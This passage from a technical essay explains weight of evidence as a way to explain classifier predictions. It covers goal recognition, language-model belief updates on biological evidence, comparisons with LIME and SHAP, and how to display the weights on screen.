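This affects which action the explanation selects. To answer "Why g2?", the program selects the action with the highest weight, which is the eighth move. To answer "Why not g1?", it selects the action with the lowest weight, which is the fifth. By change in log-odds, the fifth move is the strongest evidence against g1 and the eighth is the weakest of the four. When an agent heads steadily for its goal, the running total keeps rising, so the most recent action always has the highest weight. In one scenario from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the program selected the last of eight actions, while human annotators selected the second, which moved away from the alternative goals. The annotators still preferred the program's answers when they later compared the two.

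The "why not" explanation also includes the move the agent should have made if it had wanted the other goal. To find this move, the program plans a route to that goal from the cell where the agent stood before the selected move, and takes the first step. For g1, that step is up from cell 23 to cell 14 instead of right to cell 24.

Alshehri and colleagues timed the method on eight standard sets of goal-recognition problems. It added 1.5% to 45% to the running time according to their table, though their text gives the lower figure as 0.2%. Planning the alternative moves took up 70% to 99.7% of the added time. In the slowest set, recognition and explanation together averaged 222 seconds, and the explanation took 8.9 of those. Excluding the planning, computing the weights took less than a tenth of a second in every set, because the goal recogniser had already computed the probabilities.

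No independence assumption is needed because each probability takes the whole sequence of actions into account. The weakness is that the probabilities are based on route lengths, not on data about what agents do. If the agent's goal is g1, it has wasted eight moves, which gives g2 a weight of 0.85. If g1 had been 60 moves away, the same eight wasted moves would give a weight of only ln(68/60) = 0.13. Whether real agents with distant goals waste eight moves that much more often than agents with nearby goals is an empirical question that can't be answered with the planner.

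### A language model's changing beliefs

A large language model can read scientific evidence written as text and give a probability that a hypothesis is true. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with EDB-Bio, a benchmark of about 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". For each hypothesis, the model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability after each one. An experiment that the model never sees determines whether the hypothesis counts as supported. Half of the hypotheses count as supported.

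If p_k is the model's probability after k results, the weight of the k-th result is

w_k = logit(p_k) − logit(p_(k−1))

where logit(p) is the log-odds, and the researchers convert the difference to decibans. If a model goes from 50% to 80% after one result and then down to 70% after another, the first result has a weight of +6.0 decibans and the second has −2.3.

If a model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the change in its log-odds equals the log-likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Language models don't necessarily update this way. Two models can change their log-odds by different amounts after reading the same result, and so can one model on two readings. So w_k measures how much the result changed the model's belief, which may not match the strength of the evidence. Rounding also makes w_k less precise, because the models that wrote out their probabilities used fewer than 100 distinct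 values. A one-percentage-point change is 0.2 decibans from 50% to 51% but 3.1 from 98% to 99%.

Igoe and colleagues therefore compared the weights with what turned out to be true. They sorted updates into five tiers by size. For each tier, they compared the odds that the hypothesis was supported with the odds after updates close to zero, among cases where the model had started from a similar belief. The slope of the resulting line would be 1 if the weights were the right size on average. Every model's slope was below 1, meaning it overreacted. The lowest, 0.13, was for the open model Qwen3 answering without written reasoning. At that slope, when a result multiplies the model's odds by 10, the true odds rise only 1.35-fold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had higher slopes, but their confidence intervals still excluded 1.

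The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, with scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. The version that learned to write a probability directly reached a slope of 0.89, and was the only model whose confidence interval included 1. Another version, which outputs a number instead of text, made better forecasts but had a slope of just 0.41:

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Chance of ranking a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one |
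| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not significantly better than 0.25 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not significantly better than 0.25 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, numeric output | 0.177 | 0.820 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. A model's final probabilities can evidently be good even when each of its updates is much too large, so a good forecasting record is no reason to trust the weights it assigns to individual results.

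Reordering the evidence is a more basic test. The probability of a set of results under a hypothesis doesn't depend on their order, so if the order changes a model's final probability, no set of likelihoods could have produced its answers. Early results had about 1 deciban too much influence on the numeric version of Ibis0, the largest order bias among the Ibis0 models. Having a model reason in writing before answering reduced the bias by about half a deciban.

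Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the combined weight of a supporting and an opposing result equalled the sum of their separate weights. The untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, differed from the sum by 7.5 decibans and the numeric Ibis0 by 4.2, while the two Ibis0 models that write their answers differed by less than 1. This test is less clear-cut than the reordering test because separate weights add up only if the results are independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. Two experiments on the same cell line may well not be independent, so some of the gap could be correct behaviour, though 7.5 decibans changes the odds by a factor of more than five.

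The weights can also show which kinds of evidence most influence a model. Biologists had ranked the results by relevance, and the rank correlation between their order and the best-aligned model's weights was only 0.18 to 0.37. In the drug experiments, every model gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work by the same mechanism, and in the genetic studies, they all overweighted indirect evidence about the same genetic variant.

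### When the sum of the weights is a useful check

The four kinds of evidence need quite different things from the analyst:

| Evidence | Source of the probabilities | Independence needed for the weights to add up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks of features | A model of each block's values in each class, given earlier blocks | None |
| Concepts, each weighed separately | Frequencies of concept scores in each class of images | Concepts independent given the hypothesis and given its alternative |
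| Actions | A goal recogniser's probabilities before and after each action | None |
| Results in text | A language model's probabilities before and after each result | None |

The methods in the last two rows, for actions and text, make no assumptions, but adding up their weights can't reveal errors. Each weight is the difference between successive log-odds, so the intermediate values cancel and the sum always matches the total change, even for a language model that answers at random. With concepts, the sum can differ from the classifier's total, and a mismatch reveals overlapping or missing evidence. To find errors in the weights for actions and text, an analyst has to compare the updates with real outcomes or present the same evidence in a different order.

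## How the weights differ from LIME and SHAP scores

LIME and SHAP, both widely used, change or average over a model's inputs and record how its predictions respond. Like most software for explaining predictions, they do not compute likelihood ratios. They give each feature a signed number, as weight of evidence does, but the same measurement can have a weight of zero and a SHAP score of nearly 2.

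### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one input.

1. Describe the input as a list of switches, all on. In a text, each switch is a word, and turning it off deletes the word. In a photograph, each switch is a patch of similar pixels, and turning it off greys the patch out.
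2. Make thousands of altered copies by turning off random switches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy an influence that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the recorded probabilities, using only a few of the switches, and show its coefficients.

A measurement such as a temperature can't be deleted, so LIME also needs a rule for when its switch is on. By default, LIME cuts each continuous feature into four bins that each hold a quarter of the data, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes, and the switch is on when the copy's value falls in the same bin as the original's. If 38.1 °C and 39.5 °C share a bin, they count as the same value. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes that one other implementation chooses its bins separately for each input and another uses none, so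 two versions of LIME can score the same record differently.

The clinic patient with a fever and a clear scan has only two switches. A classifier with the correct probabilities gives these answers:

| | Scan clear | Scan abnormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever | 0.182 | 0.571 |
| No fever | 0.014 | 0.077 |

Suppose the four combinations occur equally often among the copies, and each altered feature halves a copy's influence. The fever raises the probability by 0.168 when the scan is clear and by 0.495 when it is abnormal. The patient's own scan is clear, so the fever's coefficient is two thirds of 0.168 plus one third of 0.495, which is 0.277. The same calculation gives the clear scan a coefficient of −0.281.

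The rate at which influence falls with distance is a free choice, and here it decides which feature looks more important:

| Influence left after each change | Fever | Clear scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +0.331 | −0.226 |
| 50% | +0.277 | −0.281 |
| 10% | +0.198 | −0.360 |

A linear formula also can't reproduce four unrelated numbers. With the 50% setting, the fitted formula gives the patient a probability of 0.218, while the classifier gives 0.182.

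### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the input's features one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's score as the change in the expected prediction when the feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed.

For the clinic patient, the average prediction is 0.100. Learning only of the fever moves it to 0.308, and learning only of the clear scan moves it to 0.053. If the fever comes first, it contributes +0.208 and the scan −0.126. If the scan comes first, it contributes −0.047 and the fever +0.129. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.1684 for the fever and −0.0866 for the scan. These add up to 0.0818, the difference between the average prediction and the patient's prediction of 0.1818.

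SHAP divides a change in probability among the features, using the same averaging over orders that can divide a total weight of evidence fairly. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores that add up to this change, give a missing feature zero, and are consistent, meaning that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

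Like weights for a black-box model, SHAP scores require predictions from incomplete records, and the usual shortcut again treats the features as independent. The shortcut therefore pairs fevers with scan results at the wrong rates, which for the clinic patient lowers the average prediction to 0.093 and changes the scores to +0.153 and −0.065.

Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, is LIME's regression with different influences. With four features, a copy with one or three features on gets an influence of 0.25, and a copy with two on gets 0.125. The copies with no features on and all features on get infinite influence, which forces the formula to match the average prediction and the model's actual output, respectively. LIME's influences don't force these matches, and Lundberg and Lee call the choices behind them heuristic.

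SHAP scores can be slow to calculate. Lemaire and colleagues needed 12 seconds to explain one record of 15 features with Kernel SHAP, using 690 other records to supply values for omitted features. Their exact formula for naive Bayes handled all 48,842 records of a larger dataset in under 10 seconds. LIME also has to fit a new formula for every prediction, whereas weights of evidence can all be calculated from one likelihood model.

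### What each number measures

| | LIME | SHAP | Weight of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How does the prediction change when this input changes a little? | How does the prediction get from the average to this value? | How much likelier is this value under one class than under the other? |
| Baseline | The feature switched off | The average prediction | A value equally likely under both classes |
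| Usual unit | Probability | Probability, sometimes log-odds | Log-odds |
| Scores add up to | The fitted formula's prediction, minus its constant | The prediction minus the average prediction | Final log-odds minus prior log-odds, if the weights allow for overlap between features |

The clearest practical difference between the weights and LIME or SHAP scores is how they treat the base rate. Suppose the clinic starts receiving only referred patients, half of whom have the disease, while the rates of fever and clear scans stay the same among patients with the disease and among those without it.

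| | Fever, 10% ill | Fever, 50% ill | Clear scan, 10% ill | Clear scan, 50% ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +0.277 | +0.535 | −0.281 | −0.277 |
| SHAP | +0.168 | +0.317 | −0.087 | −0.150 |
| Weight of evidence | +1.386 | +1.386 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The fever's LIME and SHAP scores nearly double, although a fever is no stronger evidence of the disease than before. The scores change because they explain changes in a probability, and the same evidence moves a probability more when it starts at 50% than when it starts at 10%. The clear scan's LIME score barely changes, but that is a coincidence of these numbers. The weight is the right measure for someone who wants to know how strong a symptom is as evidence in general.

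The weights can also differ from LIME and SHAP scores when a model ignores a feature. The second copy of the blood test has the same stand-alone weight as the copy the classifier uses, but LIME gives it a score of about zero, as does SHAP with the independence shortcut. SHAP with proper conditional averages splits the credit equally between the two copies. LIME or the shortcut version of SHAP is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know which columns the program uses.

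Ribeiro and colleagues give a real case of this kind. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the two classes were equally common, its weight in the training data would be ln 99, or about 4.6, whether or not the classifier used it.

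Alvarez-Melis and colleagues compare the difference to that between logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME and SHAP break down the probability of the class given the input, which logistic regression estimates, while weights of evidence break down the probability of the input given the class, which naive Bayes estimates. The researchers recommended the weights in 2021 for naive Bayes-type models, for models with linear log-odds, and for problems with many classes, where LIME and SHAP normally explain only the predicted class. The last advantage is partly a matter of convention, since SHAP can also explain the log-odds of one class against another, such as flu against strep throat.

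### One reading, two correct scores

SHAP can explain log-odds instead of probabilities, which removes the difference in units. The two scores still differ, and for one bell-shaped feature we can calculate the difference exactly.

Suppose a blood marker follows a normal distribution with variance σ² in both groups, with mean μ1 among the ill and μ0 among the others, and a proportion p of people are ill. Because the variances are equal, the x² terms in the Gaussian weight formula cancel. With b = (μ1 − μ0)/σ² and m = (μ1 + μ0)/2, the weight of a reading x is

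weight = b(x − m)

So the weight is zero at the midpoint between the two means. The model's log-odds are the prior log-odds plus b(x − m). SHAP subtracts the average log-odds over the whole population, where the marker averages M = pμ1 + (1 − p)μ0. The prior and the midpoint cancel, leaving

SHAP score = b(x − M)

The two scores have the same slope and different zero points. Because M − m = (p − ½)(μ1 − μ0),

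weight − SHAP score = (p − ½)(μ1 − μ0)²/σ²

The gap is the same for every patient. It is zero only if the two groups are equally common, or if the marker has the same mean in both groups and is therefore useless.

Now let the means be 0 for healthy people and 2 for ill people, with a variance of 1 and a disease rate of 1%. Then b = 2, the midpoint is 1 and the population mean is 0.02.

| Reading | Probability of disease | Weight of evidence | SHAP score on log-odds |
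| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.14% | −2 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.37% | −1 | +0.96 |
| 1 | 1% | 0 | +1.96 |
| 2 | 6.9% | +2 | +3.96 |

A reading of 1 is equally common among ill and healthy people. The patient had a 1% chance of disease before the test and still has a 1% chance after it, so a weight of zero is right.

The SHAP score of 1.96 is also correct, because it compares the patient with other people. Most people are healthy and have readings near 0, which puts their probability of disease near 0.14%. The average log-odds in the population are −6.56 and this patient's are −4.60, so the marker makes her odds seven times those of a person with average log-odds. A doctor deciding whether the result should change the diagnosis needs the weight, while an administrator asking why the program ranked this patient above most others needs the SHAP score.

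The weight of evidence and the SHAP score have opposite signs for readings between 0.02 and 1, a range that includes about a third of the population. A reading of 0.5 cuts the odds of disease to 37% of what they were, yet its SHAP score is +0.96. A user who takes a positive SHAP score as evidence for the disease will get the direction of the evidence wrong for everyone in this range.

The disagreement comes from averaging log-odds. SHAP applied to the probability would start from the average probability of 1% and give a score of zero to a reading of 1. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, Shapley values equal weights of evidence averaged over every order of the features if the model's probabilities are the true ones, the program averages over missing features given the known ones, and it averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds. Common SHAP settings break at least one of these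 conditions.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that LIME recovers the coefficients of a logistic regression if it fits log-odds with enough samples and no limit on the number of features. They conclude that its explanations would then coincide with the weights of evidence. But in this example LIME would recover b = 2, and multiplying that by the reading gives a score with a third zero point, x = 0. As in any logistic regression, the product isn't measured from the neutral value, so at x = 1 the score is 2 while the weight is 0.

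Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models contains a similar small error. They give each feature the score w(x − mean), where w is its coefficient, and set the starting value to b, the model's constant term. The starting value and scores then add up to the prediction only if the products of each coefficient and its feature's mean sum to zero. The starting value should be the average prediction.

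### Rankings and reference groups

In practice, the weights and Shapley values often rank features similarly. Lemaire and colleagues computed weights and log-odds Shapley values for a naive Bayes classifier on ten public datasets and compared how they ranked the features within each record. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. They suggest the rankings were similar because the classifier multiplies each feature's log-ratio by a coefficient, which affects both scores equally, and because the averages that SHAP subtracts may have been small or similar across features.

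A high rank correlation between the weights and SHAP scores doesn't show that their signs agree. If every SHAP score is the feature's weight shifted by the same amount, the two rankings are identical, even if the shift turns half the features from evidence against the class into apparent support for it.

The reference group can also change the ranking of features. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit data, the model declined an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her revolving credit. They explained her score by comparing her with people who had narrowly passed. When they used a broad sample of these people, the delinquency contributed most. When they used only those with similar payment histories, her revolving credit use contributed most, because this group used 27% of their credit on average.

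Lenders in the United States have to give specific reasons for declining an application, or tell applicants that they may ask for them. The official guidance on the rule, Regulation B, describes comparing the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov conclude that a weight of evidence is not such a reason, because it measures what a feature adds to what is known about default risk, while the lender has to explain the gap between the applicant's score and the score used for comparison.

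### The robustness test of 2021

An explanation that changes completely when a patient's temperature changes by a hundredth of a degree would be hard to use. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested for this with the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the scores divided by the change in the input, over all inputs close to the one being explained:

L = max ( size of the change in the scores / size of the change in the input )

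A large value means the scores are unstable, and a value near zero means they hardly respond to the input. The researchers preferred values below 1 but well above 0. They trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on standard datasets from a public repository, searched for the largest ratio near each input, and repeated the test with ten random seeds for each dataset and method. On all but one dataset, the weights of evidence were on average at least as close to 1 as the LIME and SHAP scores.

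That result supports only a weak conclusion, because Gaussian naive Bayes contains the exact likelihoods. The test therefore left out the fitted likelihood model, which is the main source of instability in weights for a black-box model.

The scores were also in different units. For the blood marker, the weight rises by 2 for each unit of the reading, so L is 2 everywhere, or 8.7 if the weight is in decibans. SHAP on the probability has an L of at most 0.5, and only about 0.02 at a reading of 1, where the probability is low and changes slowly. Lemaire and Clérot proved that the weight and SHAP on the log-odds differ by a constant in any naive Bayes classifier with two classes, so SHAP on the log-odds also has an L of exactly 2. In such a model, the weight can therefore be more robust than SHAP only because of the choice of scale or errors in SHAP's approximation.

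LIME also draws new random copies each time it runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in LIME's scores. If two runs on the same patient give slightly different scores, the numerator of L stays above zero as the inputs get closer together, so the ratio can become very large. A large L for LIME may therefore reflect random noise as well as sensitivity to the input.

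### Weighing the explanations themselves

Conti and colleagues treat this run-to-run variation as evidence for or against a hypothesis such as "sex and passenger class are the relevant features".

The prior comes from treating every combination of relevant and irrelevant features as equally likely. A hypothesis that names k features then has a prior of 1/2^k, because each named feature has an even chance of being relevant. For two features the prior is 1/4 and the prior odds are 1/3. The posterior is the share of repeated LIME or SHAP runs that select exactly the named set. So

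weight = ln ( share / (1 − share) ) + ln (2^k − 1)

If 40 of 50 runs select the pair, the odds are 4 and the weight is ln 4 + ln 3 = 2.48.

The test used 50 cases from the Titanic passenger data and a random forest that predicts who survived. The hypothesis, which historical analyses support, was that sex and passenger class matter most.

| | Weight +∞ | Finite, positive | Weight −∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
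| LIME | 27 | 23 | 0 |
| SHAP | 23 | 0 | 27 |

SHAP gave the same result on every run, so its share was always 1 or 0. In 27 cases it did not select exactly that pair, which is not necessarily an error. Conti and colleagues suggest that other features, such as age, can matter more for particular passengers, and a general statement about the disaster need not hold for each person.

One study tested LIME on synthetic data with three informative features and seven noisy mixtures of them. The researchers trained a random forest and compared LIME's top three features with both the informative features and the forest's own ranking. This separation of data, model and explanation is the most useful part of the study. When the mixtures contained little noise, LIME agreed with the forest much more than with the informative features, which suggests that the forest was using the mixtures. At high noise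 levels, the two levels of agreement converged. At some intermediate noise levels, LIME agreed with the informative features more than with the forest it was meant to explain. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood brought the two levels of agreement closer together, so the researchers suspect that the default neighbourhood was too wide.

A last experiment needed no outside answer. The hypothesis was the set of features that the tool itself selected on average, taking the top features until they covered 80% of the total score. The table counts infinite weights among 50 inputs for each dataset:

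| | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phones | Customer churn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, +∞ | 5 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| LIME, −∞ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| SHAP, +∞ | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |
| SHAP, −∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP gives the same result across runs far more often than LIME does. In the five cases of −∞ for LIME, the average explanation selected a set of features that no single run had selected. This can happen if half the runs give feature A 80% of the score and feature B 20%, and the other half do the reverse. Each run selects one feature, but the average gives each feature 50% and selects both.

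Infinite weights need smoothing, like other weights based on zero counts. Conti and colleagues used 50 runs per input in the synthetic test. If all 50 select a given pair, adding one to the counts of matches and mismatches gives odds of 51 to 1, and the weight becomes ln 51 + ln 3, about 5.0. If none do, it becomes −2.8. But adding one to each count assumes a prior of 1/2 for a match, which contradicts the prior of 1/4. Adding 0.25 to the matches and 0.75 to the mismatches instead gives 5.3 and −4.2. The number of infinite weights also depends on the number of runs. A tool that selects the same set 97% of the time has an 86% chance of selecting it in all of five runs and a 5% chance of selecting it in all of 100.

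The prior also doesn't match the posterior, because the prior of 1/4 covers every set that contains the two features, while the posterior counts only runs that select exactly those two. With seven features there are 21 possible pairs, so a tool that always picks two at random would match 4.8% of the time. A match rate of 10% is better than chance, but the formula gives it a weight of −1.1. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that the exact match may be too strict and that other priors are possible.

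The share of runs that support a hypothesis is not a posterior probability that its features are relevant. The runs differ only because the tool draws different random samples, so their agreement measures how repeatable the tool is. A program that always named the first two columns of the table would get a weight of +∞ for its own answer. Conti and colleagues reasonably call the weight stability when the hypothesis comes from the tool itself and alignment when it comes from outside. They prove that, in the first case, the weight goes to infinity as the variation between runs disappears.

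Calculating a weight of evidence from SHAP's output would require likelihoods. Suppose that, on synthetic data, SHAP selects a pair of features in 90% of the cases where the pair is relevant and in 30% of the cases where it is not. One selection would then have a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favor of the pair being relevant. Running a deterministic version of SHAP another 49 times would add no evidence, because the repeat runs would match the first whether or not the pair is relevant.

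## Showing weights of evidence on a screen

Interfaces usually show a weight of evidence as a coloured bar, with evidence for a class on one side of a zero line and evidence against it on the other. LIME and SHAP scores are often drawn the same way, so a user can't tell from the bars alone which kind of score they represent. The user also needs to see the hypothesis, its alternative, the prior, the total and the unit.

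To compare displays, suppose the clinic patient with a fever and a clear scan has two more findings. She has travelled recently, which is 1.6 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, and she has no cough, which is 0.8 times as likely. If the four findings are independent within each group, the fever has a weight of +1.386, the clear scan −0.693, the travel +0.470 and the absence of a cough −0.223. The weights add up to 0.940, which raises the probability of disease from 10% to 22%.

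### Lists, scales and bars

The simplest display is a list with two columns. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones (1984), in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems*, worked with weights of evidence in a system for patients with dyspepsia, or indigestion. The Glasgow Dyspepsia system, GLADYS, explained a conclusion with a table of the factors that contributed to it and the factors that conflicted with it, according to *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*. For the clinic patient, such a table might look like this:

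| For the disease | Weight | Against the disease | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fever | 1.386 | Clear scan | 0.693 |
| Recent travel | 0.470 | No cough | 0.223 |
| Total | 1.856 | Total | 0.916 |

The two totals show how much evidence there is on each side, which the net weight of 0.940 doesn't show. But this version leaves out the prior, so a reader who sees twice as much evidence for the disease as against it could easily conclude that the patient probably has it, when the probability is only 22%.

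A list also shows every finding as acting directly on the hypothesis. A belief network is a graph whose arrows join variables that depend directly on one another. In such a network, a finding may affect the diagnosis through several intermediate variables. *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* concerns INSITE, a system that helps users understand why a set of evidence changes a probability in a belief network. In *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, Almond, Madigan and Mosurski (1997) drew the evidence on the network so that users could follow it from a finding to a conclusion. Their displays ranged from simple colouring to detailed views.

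A nomogram is a chart for doing a calculation by eye. Martin Možina and colleagues drew nomograms for naive Bayes classifiers in 2004. Each feature has a horizontal line, with every possible value marked at its weight. The user finds the patient's value on each line, adds the weights, and reads the probability off a scale at the bottom. On the line for the scan, "clear" sits at −0.693 and "abnormal" at +1.099, so the user can see how much the result mattered. With an abnormal scan and the same other findings, the patient's probability would have been 63%.

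A nomogram therefore shows the whole model as well as one prediction. But each value must have a fixed position, so a nomogram can't represent a classifier in which the weight of a fever depends on the scan. The points also won't match the weights if every line starts at zero points for its lowest value, as is common for logistic regression. A fever would then get 2.773 points, twice its weight.

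Signed bar charts show only the patient's own values and leave out the other possible ones. Brett Poulin and colleagues published ExplainD in 2006. According to Le and colleagues, it measured weights of evidence from a naive Bayes classifier and highlighted the evidence for and against a decision. ExplainD handled problems with two classes. Todd Kulesza and colleagues later built EluciDebug, which sorts email into folders with naive Bayes and shows the words that influenced a message's classification alongside the size of each folder. Folder size is a good way to present a prior, because people don't need to know about log-odds to understand that a message is more likely to go in a fuller folder. According to Le and colleagues, however, EluciDebug did not specifically separate positive from negative evidence.

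Bars of opposite sign can be compared by length only because the weights are logarithms. Likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel, and their weights, +1.386 and −1.386, give bars of equal length. If the bars showed the ratios instead, they would be 4 and 0.25 units long, and the second would look negligible.

### The running sum

A fourth design starts at the prior and adds one finding at a time:

| Finding | Weight | Log-odds so far | Probability so far |
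| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | −2.197 | 10% |
| Fever | +1.386 | −0.811 | 31% |
| Clear scan | −0.693 | −1.504 | 18% |
| Recent travel | +0.470 | −1.034 | 26% |
| No cough | −0.223 | −1.257 | 22% |

This design includes the prior automatically and makes it hard to mistake the total weight for the conclusion. Unlike a bar chart sorted by size, it also shows the order of the findings, which matters when they overlap.

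The designer has to decide whether to draw the steps in log-odds or in probability. Recent travel adds 0.470 to the log-odds wherever it comes in the list. It adds 8 percentage points to the probability when it comes third, but would add only 5 if it came first. A chart of probabilities would be easier to read, but the steps for independent findings would change size whenever the designer changed their order.

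### Was the measure new to interpretability in 2021?

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated weight of evidence in the context of interpretability. But GLADYS had used it to explain conclusions to users decades earlier, and ExplainD had shown weights of evidence for a machine learning classifier in 2006. The claim is wrong even if limited to complex models, because Zintgraf and colleagues had applied the measure to deep image classifiers in 2017, under the same name. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues credit Spiegelhalter's 2018 lecture with advocating the measure, but his work with it went back to 1984.

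They grouped features, ruled out classes in steps, proposed estimating likelihoods for black-box models, and observed practitioners using the result. Their contribution was to combine these, which the earlier systems had mostly handled separately or not at all.

### The 2021 display

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues based their screen on five principles from research on how people explain things. An explanation should contrast the prediction with an alternative, account for every alternative, break into simple components, use quantities that people understand, and include only the most relevant facts.

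The heading names the primary hypothesis and the alternative. Below it, the upper panel lists the features or feature groups sorted by weight, with blue bars for positive weights and red bars for negative ones. Darker shades mark stronger evidence, and the horizontal axis has verbal labels for strength. The user can add up the blue bars and subtract the red ones to get the total.

The lower panel shows the prior log-odds, the total weight and the posterior log-odds. In one example from their study, a classifier assigned a news article to the category "world" with a probability of 0.99. The decomposition was

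−1.09 + 5.69 = 4.60

so "world" had a prior probability of about 25%, and the article's features did the rest.

The prior can be confusing when there are many classes. With six equally common classes, each has a probability of 1/6 and prior log-odds of −1.61. All six then seem to start at a disadvantage, although none is less likely than the others. The tutorial warns users about this and tells them to compare the priors with one another instead of interpreting their signs.

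The bars also omit each feature's actual value, so a bar of −0.7 next to "title length" doesn't show whether the title was long or short. The notebook therefore includes box plots of each feature in the training data, with a black dot for the article being explained. This could help because some participants confused a negative weight with a negative value.

The principle of including only relevant facts conflicts with the visual sum, because if the display hides small weights, the remaining bars no longer add up to the total. With a threshold of 2 in natural units, the clinic patient's screen would have no bars at all, and the lower panel would show 0.940 with nothing to explain it. One remedy is to add a bar labelled "all other findings" with the combined weight of everything hidden.

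Le and colleagues kept the blue and red bars for their house-price tool but added a drop-down list for switching between hypotheses. Because the classes were balanced, they all had the same prior, so the prior could not affect the comparison.

### Putting strength into words

Harold Jeffreys proposed the best-known set of labels for likelihood ratios. In a 1995 review, Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery reproduced a shortened version and proposed their own set. They used twice the natural logarithm of the ratio because it is on the same scale as some familiar test statistics. The table converts all the boundaries to natural logarithms.

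| Scale | First label | Second label | Third label | Fourth label | Fifth label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeffreys | Barely worth mentioning, from 0 | Substantial, from 1.15 | Strong, from 2.30 | Very strong, from 3.45 | Decisive, from 4.61 |
| Kass and Raftery | Bare mention, from 0 | Positive, from 1 | Strong, from 3 | Very strong, from 5 | |
| 2021 tutorial | Not worth mentioning, from 0 | Substantial, from 1.15 | Strong, from 2.30 | Decisive, from 4.61 | |
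| Good | Too small to perceive, from 0 | Perceptible, from 0.23 | | | |

The same evidence can get different labels on different scales. A likelihood ratio of 110 has a weight of 4.70, which is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale and in the tutorial but only "strong" on Kass and Raftery's scale.

The entry for Good gives one deciban, the smallest difference he considered perceptible, rather than a set of labels. He also suggested working with the numbers directly, since factors of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans respectively. Someone who remembers these six pairs can convert most weights back into ratios.

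Le and colleagues use seven labels, three for each direction and one in the middle for evidence that is "not significant". That term is unfortunate because it suggests a statistical test. A weight of 0.9 in this band means that the evidence is about two and a half times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, not that the difference might be due to chance. Several such weights can add up to strong evidence, so a user who ignores every "not significant" bar may discard most of the evidence for the correct answer.

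A more basic problem is that the labels describe evidence, but a word like "decisive" sounds like a conclusion. According to Good, Jeffreys always assumed even prior odds in his 1939 book, so the weight of evidence equalled the final log-odds. With even odds, a ratio of 100 gives a posterior of 99%, which is reasonable to call decisive. If the prior is one in a thousand, the same ratio gives a posterior of 9%. A classifier for rare diseases could therefore label the evidence "decisive" for a patient who probably doesn't have the disease.

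### What a cut-off of 2 means

The choice of unit also determines how strong evidence must be to appear on the screen under the suggested rule of showing only weights above 2 or below −2. On Jeffreys's scale, a weight of 2 is barely worth mentioning if the unit is the deciban, substantial if it is the bit or the natural unit, and on the threshold of decisive if it is the ban. Kass and Raftery's scale, which doubles the natural logarithm, also ends its "bare mention" category at 2, but there a 2 corresponds to a ratio of only 2.7.

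For the clinic patient, the rule hides all four findings if the weights are in natural units. In decibans, it shows the fever (6.02), the clear scan (−3.01) and the travel (2.04), and hides only the missing cough (−0.97).

The tutorial mixes two logarithm bases. Its table of labels uses natural logarithms, with boundaries at 1.15, 2.3 and 4.61, but its worked example gives log 2 as about 0.30, which is the base-10 value (the natural logarithm is 0.69). A reader who learned the scale from the example would take a weight of 2 to mean a ratio of 100, when on the table's scale it means a ratio of about 7. Printing the ratio next to each bar, as in "4 times as likely", would prevent this error.

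### Are log-odds a natural unit?

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that log-odds are easy to understand because people already think in them. They cite 1885 work by Peirce and Joseph Jastrow, which found that people's confidence was proportional to log-odds, and later hypotheses about how the brain might encode log-odds. Their other main evidence comes from experiments on how people state probabilities.

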